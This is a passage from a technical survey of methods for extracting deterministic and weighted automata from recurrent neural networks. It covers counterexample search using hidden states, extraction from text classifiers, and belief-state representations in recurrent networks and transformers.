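| Probabilistic version of Tomita's language 5 | 0% | 0% | 18.9% |

The n-gram models were clearly the best on six of the ten SPiCe problems. The comparison favours them somewhat, because they used five million strings sampled from the network, while the L* method could keep at most 5,000 prefixes and reached nearly that many states on each of the six. Even so, the n-grams' close match to the networks on these problems implies that the networks' top predictions did not often depend on distant symbols. The n-gram model fails on language 5, where the parity of all earlier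 0s and 1s matters.

The extracted automaton can depend heavily on t. On SPiCe 1, the algorithm accepted a one-state automaton with an error rate of 37.6% at t = 0.1. With t = 0.05 and no cut-off for unlikely strings, it produced 152 states and an error rate of 9.3%. *An L* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages* (2024) describes an exact version for targets that are deterministic weighted automata. A trained network rarely is one, so extraction still needs some tolerance.

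### Using hidden states to find counterexamples

Random sampling finds a counterexample only if it is reasonably common. Okudono, Waga and colleagues used the network's hidden states to guide the search in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019). They built the automata with Borja Balle and Mehryar Mohri's weighted extension of L*, in which a table is closed when every extended row is a combination of main rows, even if it doesn't equal any single main row.

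For DFAs, Weiss and colleagues partitioned the hidden states into regions and assigned each region to one automaton state. A weighted automaton has a vector of weights instead of a current state, so to answer equivalence queries, Okudono and colleagues fit a function p that estimates these weights from the network's hidden state.

1. Start with a queue that contains only the empty string.
2. Take the string with the highest priority from the queue. If the network's and automaton's values for it differ by at least 0.05, return it as a counterexample.
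3. If p conflicts with the strings checked so far, fit it again by regression.
4. Use p to count how many checked strings lead to similar weights. If there are no more than M, add every one-symbol extension of the current string to the queue. The further the string lies from those already checked, the higher the priority of its extensions.
5. Accept the automaton if the queue is empty or the next string is longer than any the network is likely to have trained on.

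To test this, they trained LSTMs to reproduce the values of randomly generated weighted automata with 10 to 20 states. When the training strings were uniformly random, the search with M = 5 had a mean squared error of 4.40 × 10⁻⁴, or a typical error of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. A plain breadth-first search took about the same time and had a mean squared error of 4.21 × 10⁻⁴, so using the hidden states gave no clear advantage.

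In a second test, the training strings never returned to a letter after leaving it, so aabccc could occur but not aaba. Okudono and colleagues report that their search with M = 2 was the most accurate overall. They suggest that a wider search finds counterexamples among strings the network never trained on, where its values are arbitrary. However, the longest breadth-first search had a lower error in at least three of the eight settings.

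They also trained an LSTM to give balanced parentheses nested N deep the value 1 − (1/2)ᴺ and all unbalanced strings 0, a function no weighted automaton can compute. The extracted automata handled one level of nesting with M = 5 and two with M = 15. The weighted automata from the random tests ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks, so they can be useful as substitutes even if nobody inspects them.

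### Weighted automata as linear networks

A weighted automaton is a kind of recurrent network. It updates its weights exactly as a second-order network updates its hidden state when the network is linear, meaning it has no squashing function σ. Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2018), in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, proved that weighted automata and linear second-order networks are equivalent for one-hot inputs, with one hidden unit for each automaton state. Linear networks also accept vectors of real numbers as inputs, and both this paper and its extended version, *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2020), adapt spectral learning to these networks.

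A DFA that matches a network on all strings shows that finitely many states are enough to describe the network's behaviour. A matching weighted automaton shows only that a small linear network is enough, and that linear network's vector of state weights can take infinitely many values.

The states of a weighted automaton are also harder to interpret. Unlike the minimal DFA, the smallest weighted automaton is not unique. For any invertible matrix B, replacing α with αB, each M(a) with B⁻¹M(a)B and β with B⁻¹β gives an equally small automaton with the same values but usually quite different weights, so a single state or transition has no fixed meaning. *Explaining recurrent neural networks using rule extraction* (van der Wart, 2020) applied spectral extraction and a DFA extraction method to a network for detecting botnets. Both methods gave automata with good fidelity, but they were too large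 or too hard to interpret to explain the network as a whole.

### Networks trained on natural language

A large vocabulary creates a further problem. In *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022) studied two LSTMs that classify text rather than predict the next word. One sorted news titles into seven topics and the other detected toxic comments. The researchers recorded each network's output probabilities after every word, grouped these outputs with k-means, and counted the transitions between clusters for each word, much as in a stochastic machine.

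The news titles contain about 206,000 words, of which 20,317 are distinct. Wei and colleagues estimate that about half of the distinct words occur at most twice. Each of these words has recorded transitions from at most two of the 40 clusters, so the other rows of its transition matrix are empty.

They filled an empty row with the word's transitions from other clusters, giving more weight to clusters with similar outputs, and added a fixed probability of staying in the same cluster. They then gave the automaton some probability of staying where it is at every word, so that earlier words keep some influence. They also added altered copies of the training sentences, with some words replaced by synonyms or by a marker for unknown words. The table gives the fidelity after each change.

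| Method | News topics | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Leave empty rows at zero | 26% | 57% |
| Give every cluster equal probability | 60% | 86% |
| Use transitions from similar clusters | 80% | 91% |
| Also allow staying put at every word | 82% | 92% |
| Also add altered sentences | 84% | 94% |

Most of the improvement comes from how the method fills in transitions it never observed, so much of the automaton reflects assumptions about similar clusters rather than recorded behaviour. Clustering the outputs also merges prefixes that have similar current outputs but different continuations. In the toy network, it would group the hidden states 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 because all three accept. This may matter less in text classification, where the output after each word is already a provisional classification of the text so far. A model that added up a score for each word might also agree with these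 networks fairly often, but Wei and colleagues do not test one. A later paper on the same approach, *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023), adds ways to use the extracted transitions as explanations.

### Belief states

The methods above start from the network and look for an automaton. Another line of work starts from the process that generated the training data and asks what a perfect predictor would have to remember. An observer who knows the process but can't see its current state can still calculate the probability of each state from the symbols so far. These probabilities form the belief state. With M(x) for the product of the matrices of the symbols in x, and **1** for a column of ones, the belief state after x is

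b(x) = α M(x) / (α M(x) **1**).

A probabilistic automaton's belief state consists of its state weights after reading x, rescaled to add up to 1. The belief state is enough to calculate the probability of every continuation.

In the Reber grammar, the letters so far always determine the node. Each belief state therefore gives one node probability 1, and there are only six belief states. In the invented two-state generator, the letters never determine which state it picked. Each further a lowers the probability of state 2, which is 1/(2ⁿ + 1) after n a's.

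| Number of a's | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of state 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/9 | 1/17 |

No value repeats, so a generator with two states has infinitely many belief states. We should not expect a network trained on its strings to have hidden states in a few tight clusters, even if it predicts perfectly.

We can expect recurrent networks to retain this information because prefixes that call for different predictions after some continuation need different hidden states, as in networks that accept or reject strings. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) makes the related point that a recurrent network that predicts the next symbol as well as possible must store everything about the past that helps predict the entire future. This argument applies only to perfect predictors and does not establish how they arrange the information.

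How networks arrange belief states in their activations is an empirical question. The 2024 paper found that transformers, which have no recurrence, represent belief states linearly, so a linear probe can read them from the activations. It also reports that follow-up work found the belief states of the same processes in recurrent networks. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) calls the linear form universal across several kinds of network, including recurrent ones. Both papers study transformers and cite other work for the recurrent case. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) and *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extend the idea to more complex representations and to large language models. There is therefore much less direct evidence for recurrent networks than the number of papers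 suggests.

*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that, for some data, a next-symbol predictor can work correctly even though the vector that feeds its output layer is not a belief state. This does not necessarily contradict the theory, because that vector need not be the network's whole memory. A transformer can also use earlier symbols, and an LSTM can keep information in its memory cell that does not affect its current output. The result is a reason to probe everything a recurrent network carries forward, not just the part its output layer uses.

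A linear probe could also recover belief states from an untrained network. In many processes the most recent symbols largely determine the belief state, and these symbols already shape the hidden states before training. Probing for belief states therefore needs the same comparison with an untrained network as cluster analysis does.

If a network tracks infinitely many belief states, any automaton with one set of predictions per state can only approximate it, and the number of states needed depends on the tolerance t. For the two-state generator, two states are enough at t = 0.1, but t = 0.01 requires six, and smaller tolerances require more. A weighted automaton needs two states and no tolerance, because it updates the probabilities directly instead of grouping them.
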